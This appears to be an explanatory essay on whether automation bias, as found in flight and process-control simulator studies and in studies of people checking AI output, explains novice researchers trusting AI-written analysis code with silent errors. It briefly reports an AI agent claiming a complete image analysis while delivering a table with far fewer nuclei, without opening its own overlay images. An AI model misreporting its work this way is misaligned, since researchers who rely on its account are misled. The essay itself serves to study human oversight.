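# Automation bias and unverified AI-written research code: whether novice overreliance and failures of AI oversight are the same problem

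## The two failures being compared, and what it would mean for one to predict the other

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Psychologists first measured it in people flying simulated aircraft, and the term now also covers doctors and others who work with advice from artificial intelligence (AI). A newer problem looks similar. Researchers who cannot read computer code ask an AI system to write their analysis, run the script, and build their results on whatever it produces. In both cases, people accept a wrong answer from a machine. It matters whether they do so for the same reason, because a common remedy for automation bias is to make people check more often, and checking helps only those who can recognise an error when they see it.

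AI coding agents, programs that write, run and revise code on their own, have made the question pressing. Barnes (2026), an astronomer, writes in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* that an agent can produce thousands of working lines in minutes, and a person may then need days or weeks to become convinced that they are accurate. Barnes warns that scientists may trust the AI too much and leave the validation unfinished. Barnes also worries that too little trust will keep researchers from submitting good work, and thinks this is arguably the worse outcome.

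### A merge and a diagnosis

Suppose a biologist has one table listing the 200 patients in a trial with the treatment each received, and another from the hospital laboratory with their blood results. The biologist asks an AI for a script that merges the tables on patient number and plots the blood result by treatment. The laboratory typed 20 of the patient numbers in a different format, P-017 instead of P017, and the script drops those patients because it keeps only patient numbers that appear in both tables. Another 20 patients had a second blood test, so each of them fills two rows. The merged table therefore has 160 + 40 = 200 rows, as the biologist expected. The script runs without an error message and the plot looks reasonable. But if doctors ordered second tests for the patients who worried them, the sicker patients count twice, which skews the comparison of treatments.

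Although the figures are fictitious, merges ordinarily work this way. *Merges and Joins* (2026), a guide from the data editor of the *Journal of Political Economy*, explains that a merge that keeps only matches silently drops the other rows, and that a row with several matches appears once per match. The dplyr package for the statistics language R prints a warning when the linking values repeat in both tables, but in the biologist's case they repeat in only one, so no warning appears.

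A good programmer could read the biologist's script and find nothing wrong with it, because the fault is a mismatch between the script and the data. *Beyond Reproducible Research* (Peng, 2026) gives a smaller example. One table lists a country as US, the other lists it as USA, and the analyst wants three merged rows. Of the four standard kinds of merge, one returns six rows, two return three rows with an empty column, and one returns no rows. R reports no error for any of them. Peng points out that nobody could foresee this from the code without knowing what the data look like.

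AI-written code goes wrong in the same places. *DataSage* (2025) records a merge of sales figures with marketing data in which one table stored dates as text and the other as date objects. Nothing matched, and such an empty result leads to the false conclusion that a campaign had no impact. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) describes a merge of hourly geomagnetic readings from files without a header row. The code read the first row of data as column names, and the merged table came out 260 times too long, again with no error message. A simple rule that flags any step multiplying the rows more than fivefold caught the error. That rule would miss the error in the biologist's merge, where 200 rows go in and 200 come out, but counting distinct patients would catch it, since only 180 remain.

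A silent error is a mistake in code that runs without an error message and gives a plausible result. Such errors are common in AI data analysis, at least on test problems. *Fail Loudly* (2026) counted them across 1,054 benchmark tasks and found 405 for one AI agent, DS-STAR, and 289 for a system that adds explicit checks while the code runs. *BIABench* (2026), a set of tests on microscope images, gives an example. The model GPT-5.6 Sol reported a complete analysis of 27 image stacks with 1,609 cell nuclei, but the table it delivered contained 266, and the reference answer had 2,062. The experimental conditions also came out in the wrong order, which inverted the biological conclusion. The mistake was visible in 27 overlay images that the agent had produced but never opened.

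Now suppose an alarm sounds in a chemical plant, and a diagnostic aid tells an experienced operator that a valve is leaking. The true fault is a blocked pipe. The operator could open flow and pressure readings that rule out a leak with one click, and reads such figures every day, but orders a repair of the valve without checking them. In laboratory versions of this situation, experimenters can remove any doubt about which source to trust. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka told participants that the aid could be wrong and that their other instruments were always accurate.

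Both the operator and the biologist could have found evidence against the wrong answer. The operator who clicks sees a pressure reading and knows at once that there is no leak. The biologist who opens the script sees unfamiliar code, and on opening the merged table sees 200 rows. Even an explicit warning may not help. DataScience+'s *In R, a missing value is a join key* describes a merge that turned 261 rows into 321 because blank country codes matched one another. R printed a warning about an unexpected many-to-many relationship, but the warning didn't mention missing values. Someone who understands merges would know to check the data, but a novice could see the warning and still not realize that anything was wrong with it.

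### The terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The closely related problem of automation complacency is insufficient monitoring of an automated system that usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to each. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. Both novices and experts show complacency and bias, and practice or instruction does little to remove them.

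Skitka distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. In the merge example, the biologist makes an omission error if the AI delivers the script without mentioning the 20 lost patients and the biologist does not notice. The biologist makes a commission error if the AI adds a note that all patients matched and the biologist copies it into a manuscript. Software without AI can give similar false reassurance. One merge command in the statistics program Stata can pair rows only by their order in the file and still report every row as matched, which the JPE Data Editor says gives false confidence.

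Omissions are a particular hazard with AI analysis because current models seldom say that the data cannot answer the question. In *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) took answerable questions about spreadsheets and deleted or contradicted the data needed to answer them, so that the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification. The best of eight models, GPT-5.5, averaged 24%, with full marks given for a clear refusal and half marks for a partial one. The models usually failed by making a plausible assumption and continuing the calculation.

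Overreliance, the broadest of these terms, means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, whatever the cause. Definitions differ by discipline, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds agreement that overreliance is usually unintentional, grows out of misplaced trust or expectations, and produces measurable failures of judgment. Both the operator and the biologist fit this description. "Automation bias" is narrower because it implies that the person had a working way of finding and weighing information and let the machine's output replace it. It is an open question whether a biologist who cannot read code ever had one.

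That biologist is a novice researcher, meaning someone who knows a scientific field but can read little or none of the code being used. A full professor can be a novice in this sense. Many novices practice what programmers call vibe coding. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines this as describing the goal in ordinary language and judging the result by running the code instead of reading it. Running the code exposes crashes, but silent errors do not cause crashes. A faulty merge is one of the easier silent errors to catch, because a patient count can expose it. The Transmitter's *Should neuroscientists 'vibe code'?* describes a harder case, in which an AI chooses a filter for smoothing brain-scan data based on patterns learned in training, without reasoning about the experiment. Researchers need to be able to explain that choice to tell whether it suits their question.

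In an AI oversight task, a person must review, approve or correct what an AI system recommends or does. A doctor checking an AI's reading of a scan fits this definition, and strictly speaking, a biologist deciding whether to use an AI's script does too. That is a reason to expect some connection between research on novice overreliance and research on AI oversight. But the biologist may not have been able to do the task without the AI, as the doctor could have.

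The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that the worst performers at a task overestimate their performance the most. *Unskilled and unaware of it* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) reported the effect in tests of humour, grammar and logic. It proposed that the unskilled carry a "dual burden" because the lack of skill that causes their mistakes also keeps them from seeing those mistakes. Psychologists dispute how much of the pattern this explains. Calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy, is a measure that is neutral in that dispute.

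Verification friction means any step added to a workflow to make a person check an output before accepting it. A box marked "I have reviewed this code" is a weak form of friction. A cognitive forcing function is friction that requires the person to make their own judgment, such as answering before seeing the AI's answer; *Trusting the Tool* (2026) counts it among the measures that reduce overreliance on AI advice. For the merge, the biologist might have to write down, before running anything, how many different patients the final table should contain. Peng proposes building such expectations into the analysis itself, so that the program stops with an error, instead of failing silently, when the merged table lacks the stated rows, columns or values.

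### Three meanings of "predict"

At its most modest, the claim that overconfident novices predict failures of AI oversight could mean that novices and people overseeing AI make the same kind of error. One can test this by sorting each group's mistakes and checking whether they fall into the same categories, as the merge and the diagnosis do. However, such similarities are easy to find, and similar errors can need different remedies. For example, a proofreader who skips a page and one who cannot read the language will both miss a misprint on it.

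The claim could also mean that the same people are prone to both failures. If so, a laboratory might use a short coding exercise to decide who should supervise an AI. Testing this requires people who do both tasks. An experimenter would measure how far each participant's confidence in judging code exceeds their accuracy, then check whether the most overconfident participants also miss the most AI errors in another setting. Comparing group averages isn't enough, because novices and operators might let through equal numbers of wrong outputs even if a person's performance on one task doesn't predict their performance on the other.

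The causal version of the claim matters most in practice. If the same causes operate in both settings, the same remedies should work in both, and decades of research on operators would transfer to research code. Only trials that add the same friction to both kinds of work can show this. Training offers another test. A course on merging tables should help the biologist a great deal if the trouble is ignorance of how merges fail, but it should do little good if the trouble is automation bias and Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instruction cannot prevent it.

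One of these claims can be true without the other. Performance on the two tasks might be correlated because careless people do badly at both, even if most errors in code come from ignorance and most errors at the control panel come from haste.

### Check rate and detection rate

A small formula helps to keep haste and ignorance apart. It comes from no published study and serves only as an illustration. Let e be the share of an AI's outputs that are wrong. Let c be the check rate, the share of outputs that a person checks at all, and d the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the person recognises as wrong when checking them. A wrong output can slip through because the person never checks it, which happens in a share 1 − c of cases, or because the person checks it and sees nothing amiss, which happens in a share c × (1 − d). Together these make 1 − c × d, so that, as a share of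 all outputs,

undetected errors = e × (1 − c × d)

An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten (e = 0.10). An operator who checks 40% of outputs and catches 90% of the errors in them (c = 0.4, d = 0.9) passes undetected errors in 0.10 × (1 − 0.36), or 6.4%, of all outputs. A novice who checks 90% of outputs but understands little of them, and so catches only 20% of the errors (c = 0.9, d = 0.2), passes 0.10 × (1 − 0.18), or 8.2%. From outside, the two look about equally unreliable. If both checked every output (c = 1), the operator's figure would fall to 1%, but the novice's would fall only to 8%. Raising the novice's detection rate to 0.9 would bring that figure down to 1.9% without any change in the original check rate.

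The value of e changes the size of the problem but not the comparison between the two people. A rate of one in ten may be too low. *Fail Loudly* counted 405 silent errors for DS-STAR, or 38% of its tasks, though benchmark problems may not resemble a laboratory's daily work.

The formula assumes that checking is unrelated to whether an output is wrong. Real people check what looks odd, so they will catch more errors than the formula implies when the errors look odd. But silent errors look fine by definition, so suspicion is a poor guide to finding them. The formula also holds d fixed while c rises. Someone who has to check everything may check each item less carefully, in which case the operator's 1% is too optimistic.

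The detection rate d is also not a fixed trait of a person. Judging whether scientific code does its job is hard even for expert developers, according to *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), so nobody's d is close to 1 in every case. It also depends on the kind of check. The biologist may have almost no chance of finding the fault by reading the merge script line by line, but finds it in a minute by counting distinct patients. Friction that only demands another look acts on c, while friction that steers novices toward a check they are competent to do also acts on d, and could work where the first kind fails.

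Overconfidence can make a novice underestimate undetected errors, check less often, or both. A novice whose true detection rate is 0.2 but who believes it is 0.9 will think that 1.9% of outputs are undetected errors, when the figure is 8.2%. This miscalibration does not itself change the check rate, c. But the same belief might also persuade the novice that checking is hardly needed, which would lower c. Only this second effect resembles the failure of the operator, who can read the instruments well but does not look at them.

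## Flight and process-control simulator experiments

Most of what psychologists know about operators who can read their instruments but do not look at them comes from simulators, where an experimenter can decide exactly when an aid will go wrong and record how people respond. The most useful experiments also include a group that works without the aid. If this group avoids the aided group's mistakes, the task was not too hard, and the aid must have changed how people worked.

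### An aid that failed twelve times in a hundred

Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. In one quarter of the screen, the student used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol lined up with a moving circle. This task was continuous and took the most attention. Another quarter showed the aircraft's position on a map, and each time it passed a coloured triangle, the student had to press the button for the right radio frequency. The third quarter held four gauges. When a gauge moved into its red zone, the student had ten seconds to press the matching button, or a reset button if three gauges went red together. Only half of the students had an automated aid, which displayed messages in the last quarter announcing events and recommending what to do.

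The flights contained 100 map and gauge events. The aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six, and gave a wrong directive for six others. Skitka had warned the aided students about the aid but told them the other instruments were accurate. In a questionnaire at the end, all of them still remembered that those instruments were accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while students without it missed 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one aided student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

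The discussion in Skitka's report puts the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events at 65%, but their average of 2.44 misses would make it 59%. The 65% may be a slip for the share of wrong directives that students followed, since 3.92 out of six is 65%. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the experiment in a journal as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). A trade-press account of that version, Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), agrees with the averages. It reports that students missed 41% of unannounced events with the aid and 3% without it, and that the error rate on the wrong directives was 65%.

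Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Skitka reports the first and last rows of the table below, and the middle rows follow from the error counts, apart from small rounding differences.

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
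| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The unaided students seem to have perfect scores in the third row, presumably because they never received a wrong directive to resist. According to the abstract of the 1999 article, people without the aid outperformed those with it on a monitoring task. That is true of the events on which the aid failed, but not of all events taken together.

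The table also allows a rough estimate of how reliable an aid must be to help overall. The aid raised correct responses by about 0.13 per event when it was right and lowered them by about 0.52 when it failed. If students had relied on it equally whatever its reliability, it would have stopped helping overall once it failed on about one event in five.

The students underestimated the aid's reliability, so exaggerated faith in it does not seem to explain their errors. On average, they thought that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its directives were right, but the true figure was 94% for both. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66), as did those who believed that it made their responses more accurate (0.59).

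Students who gave higher estimates of the share of wrong directives followed fewer wrong directives (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's text interprets this the opposite way, as a sign that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, and calls the results somewhat contradictory. But if the labels in the correlation table are right, students were estimating how often the aid failed, and there is no contradiction. Even then, the correlation doesn't show that suspicion prevented errors, because students who caught more wrong directives would have had more failures to remember when they answered the questionnaire.

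Skitka told Aviation Today that people like to take short cuts. The magazine adds, from social psychology, that people put less effort into a task they share, even with a computer, and tend to defer to computers as authorities. Reduced effort on shared tasks fits the correlation with offloading responsibility. Skitka found no significant difference in steering between aided and unaided students, and the aided students rated the work as no easier. This suggests that they weren't sensibly neglecting the gauges to concentrate on steering, which should have made them steer better.

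Reading a gauge takes no expertise, and students without the aid noticed nearly all six critical events after just two five-minute practice runs. Their detection rate in the formula for undetected errors was therefore close to 1, so the aid's main effect must have been on how often people looked at the gauges.

### Professional pilots

Professional pilots, who have more to lose than undergraduates flying for course credit, also acted on false automated alerts. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, experimenters reminded the pilots that an engine fire would show up on five other indicators besides the central alerting display. When that display later showed a false fire warning, virtually every pilot shut down the engine. Yet the same pilots wrote afterwards that a message on that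 display alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

That account includes no group without the display, so the result alone cannot show how much the automation contributed. In a separate study mentioned in the magazine, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem automatically.

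Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias* (1998), tested pilots of glass-cockpit aircraft, where computer displays replace most of the dials. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors. The experimenters also varied how far pilots had to account for their performance, on the theory that people who must justify themselves will be more careful, but accountability made no significant difference.

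In a post hoc analysis, Mosier and colleagues did find that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to err. This is much weaker evidence than the null result, because nobody assigned the pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, and catching an error may make a pilot feel more accountable. Airline pilots already answer for their mistakes at work, so an experimenter's demand may add little, which could explain the null result.

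The pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had not been there. When they explained their decisions, they described signs that one would expect to see if the automation had been right. Interviews are therefore a poor way to find out whether people checked, and experimenters have to record what participants looked at instead.

### Which readings people opened

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, used a simulation that hid each instrument reading until the participant clicked on it, and hid it again after ten seconds. This let the computer log which readings each person opened before accepting a diagnosis, and for how long.

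AutoCAMS simulates the life-support system of a space capsule. The system normally runs by itself, but nine faults can occur in the oxygen and nitrogen supplies, including a blocked valve, a leaking valve and a defective sensor. When an alarm comes on, the operator must diagnose the fault and send the right repair order, then control the affected supply by hand during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, the operator must record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds and click on an icon whenever one appears. Each fault has its own symptoms. Two to four readings are enough to confirm most diagnoses, but the hardest also require the operator to intervene in the system to tell two possible causes apart.

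The first experiment had 56 engineering students, none of whom had used AutoCAMS before. They learned to identify and manage every fault in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and all of them passed a test at the end. On the second day the experimenters divided them at random into four groups of 14. One group worked unaided throughout, and the other three received an automatic diagnosis with each alarm. One of these three received only the diagnosis. For another, the aid also listed the actions to take, and for the last it carried out the actions once the operator confirmed. The aid was always right during practice, but the experimenters told the three groups that it was not perfect and that they must check its diagnoses before ordering a repair.

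In the first block, the aided groups diagnosed six faults without the aid and got between 81% and 86% right. Over the next three blocks, the aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly, and the groups' accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The aid's nineteenth and last diagnosis was wrong, and 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

The kind of aid made no significant difference. The wrong diagnosis misled 43% of those who received only a diagnosis, 50% of those who also received a list of actions, and 36% of those whose aid carried the actions out. In an earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues cite, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found that when pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail, bad advice hurt their performance more if the aid also recommended an action. With 14 people in each group, the Berlin experiment could easily have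 missed such an effect.

According to the click log, 11 of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. The other seven had left the check incomplete. This was surprising because students who simply trusted the aid would be expected to open few readings or none.

While the aid was right, the students who would later miss its mistake spent about as long on each reading as those who would catch it. On the nineteenth fault, when the aid was wrong, those who caught the mistake slowed down, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

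Eleven students opened every reading and still missed the wrong diagnosis. Even if all 24 students who caught it had also opened every reading, a complete check by a trained operator revealed the error at most 69% of the time (24 of 35), although 93% of unaided operators diagnosed the same fault. Unlike the invented operator in the earlier example, who skips most checks but does the rest well, these students checked nearly everything and overlooked much of what they opened.

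### Three routes to a commission error

Manzey and colleagues acknowledged that the time spent on each reading was not conclusive, and ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students to find out what people had taken in. All of them used the aid that carried out the repair once the user confirmed it. At the end of the session, the aid again gave a wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected it, and the student then answered a questionnaire about which diagnosis the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings compared.

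Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. By comparing the log with the questionnaire, the experimenters could separate three ways of getting there:

- Incomplete checking: six students had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Looking without taking it in: four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- Discounting contrary evidence: one had opened everything, could report the contradiction, and followed the aid anyway. He could give no clear reason.

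Before this, researchers had generally recognised the first and the last of the three. The rarest was weighing the evidence badly, where a person sees both the gauge and the message and sides with the message, although this is what the name "automation bias" suggests. In 16 of the 29 commission errors across the two experiments, the person had opened all the evidence against the aid.

Three of the four students who had looked at the data without taking it in reported that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, although it was much lower. The flow would have been standard if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. These students may never have registered the number, or they may have forgotten it within moments and remembered the value the diagnosis implied, much as the pilots remembered cues that were not there. The questionnaire cannot completely distinguish between these explanations.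 But forgetfulness alone would also have affected the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, and only four of them could not recall everything they had opened.

Four people is a small sample to base a category on, but there is some support from outside the laboratory's student volunteers. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) that tracked pilots' eyes. Pilots looked directly at the indicator showing the flight computer's mode and still made errors about the mode.

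The share of people who follow wrong advice varies widely between experiments. In earlier studies with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not checked it properly. The figure was 43% in the first of the 2012 experiments. It was 12.5% in the second, partly because half of the students had already seen the aid fail once, and that half made only two of the 11 errors. The ceiling on the detection rate was therefore higher in the second experiment, at 94% (77 of 82), than in the first, at 69%. Trained people evidently do check inattentively, but these numbers do not establish how often.

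### Checks that take more work

In the first experiment, students also checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. While the aid was right, they completed 97.6% of the necessary steps for faults that needed only two readings, 93.1% for faults that needed three or four, and 91.1% for those that also required interventions. On the hardest faults, students whose aid carried out the repairs skipped more steps than the others did. They generally opened the readings but skipped the interventions, the only part of the check that required them to operate the system.

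A fall of 6.5 percentage points is small, but it means the share of omitted steps rose from 2.4% to 8.9%. Harder faults also differ from easier ones in more than the number of clicks, so the effort of checking may not be the only cause. The experimenters had also just told the students to check every diagnosis. Someone who had no instructor and a slower check to do might skip more of the steps.

Manzey and colleagues regard part of the reduction in checking as a sensible way to save effort. Over the three aided blocks, the students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while still opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. They could do this because they knew which readings were essential. A biologist who wants to spend less time checking a merge has no comparable basis for deciding to keep the count of distinct patients and drop another check.

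### Wrong advice and missing advice

In Skitka's experiment, students followed 65% of the wrong directives and missed 41% of the unannounced events. This suggests that a wrong message does more harm than no message, but the two kinds of event also differed in other ways. Students had to press a button to follow a wrong directive, but they could miss an unannounced event by doing nothing.

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two more directly. Participants managed a simulated process-control system with an aid that gave perfect advice for several trials, then failed for the first time without warning. When it failed, one group received wrong advice and another received none. A control group worked without an aid from the start.

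When its advice was correct, the aid made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced the workload. Both kinds of failure undid these gains. People took longer and were somewhat less accurate when the advice was gone, and their accuracy fell much further when it was wrong. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of missing advice to complacency and the effect of wrong advice to automation bias. They recommend that an aid flag low-confidence advice.

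When advice disappears, people have a reason to investigate for themselves. Researchers using AI-written analysis code rarely have that prompt. A researcher who asks for a merge gets one, and Shi and colleagues found in spreadsheet tests that models seldom decline to answer, even when the data cannot support an answer. Silent errors in code, such as the sick patients counted twice in the biologist's table, are closer to a wrong diagnosis than to a missing one. If the process-control result carries over, they are also the more damaging of the two failures.

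### Attention as the common cause

Parasuraman and Manzey saw attention as central to both complacency and automation bias. They proposed that when an aid usually works, people withdraw attention from the information it covers, to a degree that depends on the person, the situation and the aid. An operator may then miss a reading that contradicts the aid, either by leaving it unopened or by opening it out of habit while thinking about something else.

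Drifting attention explains several findings that trust alone does not. Skitka's students relied heavily on an aid that they underrated. Most of the students who followed wrong diagnoses in AutoCAMS still opened readings, as their instructors had told them to. If people don't choose to let their attention drift, it makes sense that ordering pilots to be accountable had so little effect.

Manzey and colleagues describe how attention might decline over time. Each correct diagnosis raises trust a little, and higher trust leads to less checking. Because the aid is usually right, checking less has no bad consequences, which encourages people to check even less. A failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one. Their second experiment tested this account by showing some students five correct diagnoses before the critical failure and others 20. The account predicts more errors after 20,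 but there were six errors after five correct diagnoses and five errors after 20, in groups of 44. Among students who had not yet seen a failure, trust ratings did rise with good experience, but the checking of essential readings did not fall significantly from block to block. The effect of a single failure therefore has good support, but the gradual decline in checking does not, at least within one afternoon.

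Attention is also only part of the explanation, since the one student who saw the contradiction and followed the aid anyway was paying attention. The strongest correlation in Skitka's experiment was with offloading responsibility, or seeing the task as someone else's job. People probably pay less attention to such tasks, so the two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies.

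### Participants who had learned to find the fault

All of these participants could do the task. Skitka's students had practised reading the gauges, the pilots were experienced professionals, and the AutoCAMS students had passed a test on the faults. The experimenters wanted this because a missed fault can be blamed on the aid only if the person was able to find it. Manzey and colleagues cite the training to argue that students who opened every reading and still erred had not misunderstood what they saw.

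No group in these studies received the aid without the training, so the experiments do not show how people behave if they never learned to find the fault. They might check less, because checking would achieve little, or more, because they felt unsure of themselves.

The biologist's case also has no real counterpart to the unaided group. Without the AI, most researchers who cannot write code would produce no merged table, so there is no unaided performance that the AI could have made worse.

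Other differences matter less but support the same conclusion. Skitka could tell participants that the gauges were always right, whereas a researcher has to work out which number in an analysis to trust that much. The simulator participants were also steering or logging readings while they checked, and they had only hours to form habits, whereas a real operator would have months or years. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge this short exposure as a limitation of their results.

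The AutoCAMS method could nevertheless separate inattention from ignorance if trained and untrained people were given the same aid. An untrained person might open every reading and still accept the wrong diagnosis, leaving the same click log as the 11 trained students who did so. Their questionnaire answers would differ, because a trained student who was not paying attention reports that the nitrogen flow was normal, whereas an untrained person might correctly report that it was low without knowing that this ruled out the diagnosis. Similarly, the biologist who has looked at the merged table can say that it has 200 rows without knowing what that number shows about the merge.

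## Studies of people overseeing AI systems

In the simulator studies, people had to check the aid while doing other tasks, and a gauge always showed the right answer. People who review a modern AI system's output may have no other task, but they may also have nothing as reliable to check the output against. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias persists with AI tools, including in medical diagnosis, and that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. The report's most detailed example is an experiment in which people corrected an AI's reading of company reports.

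### Correcting an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, showed 2,784 online workers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a suggested figure for one year and one category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the worker had to judge whether it was correct. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. They scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right.

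Half of the workers, chosen at random, had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The researchers also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all incorrect, and whether the most accurate 10% of workers would earn a bonus of £0.75.

Only the typing requirement made a clear difference. Workers who had to supply a figure rejected fewer of the wrong suggestions, which is the result Bengio and colleagues cite. But these workers also rejected fewer of the right ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Accuracy did not differ in a regression that adjusted for the workers' characteristics.

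If workers accepted u percentage points more of the wrong suggestions and rejected o percentage points fewer of the right ones, accuracy changed by (3o − 4u)/7 percentage points. For accuracy to rise, o must have been more than a third larger than u. The extra work made people more willing to accept suggestions, right or wrong. Beck and colleagues attribute this to saving effort, but some workers may have looked for a better figure and found that the AI's was right. Either way, the change is harmful if a missed error does much more harm than a needless rejection.

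Much larger differences appeared between kinds of error. Workers caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Random guessing would have caught half. Workers were evidently making their own judgments on these harder tables, with too little knowledge to make them well, rather than deferring to the AI, because most of them also overruled it on a table where its figure was right. Seeing that the figure was right required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers judged that table correctly.

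About 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those who viewed AI less favourably rejected more suggestions, both right and wrong, and were more accurate overall. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance. But more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, which favoured anyone inclined to reject them. With an AI that is right nine times out of ten, the same scepticism might lower accuracy. The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it cannot show how many mistakes the AI caused.

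### Pathologists who changed their minds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured what people could do alone. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the same experts estimated the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model that made its own mistakes. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit.

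To measure automation bias, the researchers used a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. They counted a case when an expert's unaided estimate was on the correct side of the threshold, the AI's was on the wrong side, and the expert's aided estimate was also on the wrong side. This happened in 38 of the 560 aided estimates, or 7%. Experts followed the AI from the wrong side to the correct one slightly less often, in 29 estimates. Mean error still fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

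The 7% is hard to interpret. Its denominator includes cases in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate among experts who were initially right must be higher. But nobody repeated the task without the AI. An expert who says 24% one week could easily say 26% two weeks later, so some of the 38 reversals would probably have happened anyway.

Rosbach and colleagues measured anchoring separately. Anchoring means giving too much weight to a number one has been shown, and they captured it by how far each expert moved toward the AI's estimate:

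reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI's|)

Reliance is 0 for an expert who ignores the AI and 1 for one who adopts its number. The average was 0.51. Suppose an expert says 20% alone, sees the AI's 40%, and settles on 30%. Reliance is then 0.5. If the true figure is 22%, this also counts as automation bias, because the expert has moved from the correct side of the 25% line to the wrong one, even without fully accepting the AI's answer. The two measures therefore overlap, and the researchers treat anchoring as a facet of automation bias.

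Moving halfway toward the AI's estimate can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and about equally good estimates is usually better than either. It is a mistake when the AI is worse than the expert. The experts still moved toward the AI in those cases, though less far.

Reversals were equally common with and without the time limit, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. Time pressure made experts rely on the AI more, raising average reliance from 0.48 to 0.54. Reversals ended an average of 27.8 percentage points from the truth under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it, but this difference is tentative because each group had only 19 cases.

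Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Those who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on it less, although that effect was small. Experts who were more confident in their aided estimates relied on it more. A novice researcher who could not have written the analysis has no unaided estimate, and so can be confident only in the aided one. In this study, that kind of confidence accompanied greater reliance.

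Even an expert's detection rate may fall over time. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to find tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced.

### Whether low stakes inflate the effect

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments with AI systems that explain their recommendations. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, but these numbers are approximate because it lists one study twice and its subgroups add up to ten.

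Five of the studies that found the bias recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers made judgments in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant training but gave them tasks unlike their work. Medical students, for example, labelled articles by topic. When experts did realistic tasks, three studies found much weaker evidence of the bias and four found none.

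Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that people with no incentive to review the AI properly account for much of the effect. This is plausible because someone paid per task earns more by finishing quickly. But offering a bonus did not improve accuracy among the workers correcting emissions figures, although the bonus was small and most of them could not win it. Low stakes are not necessary for the bias either, because pathologists doing a familiar task sometimes abandoned correct judgments, and professional pilots in simulators shut down engines in response to a false alarm.

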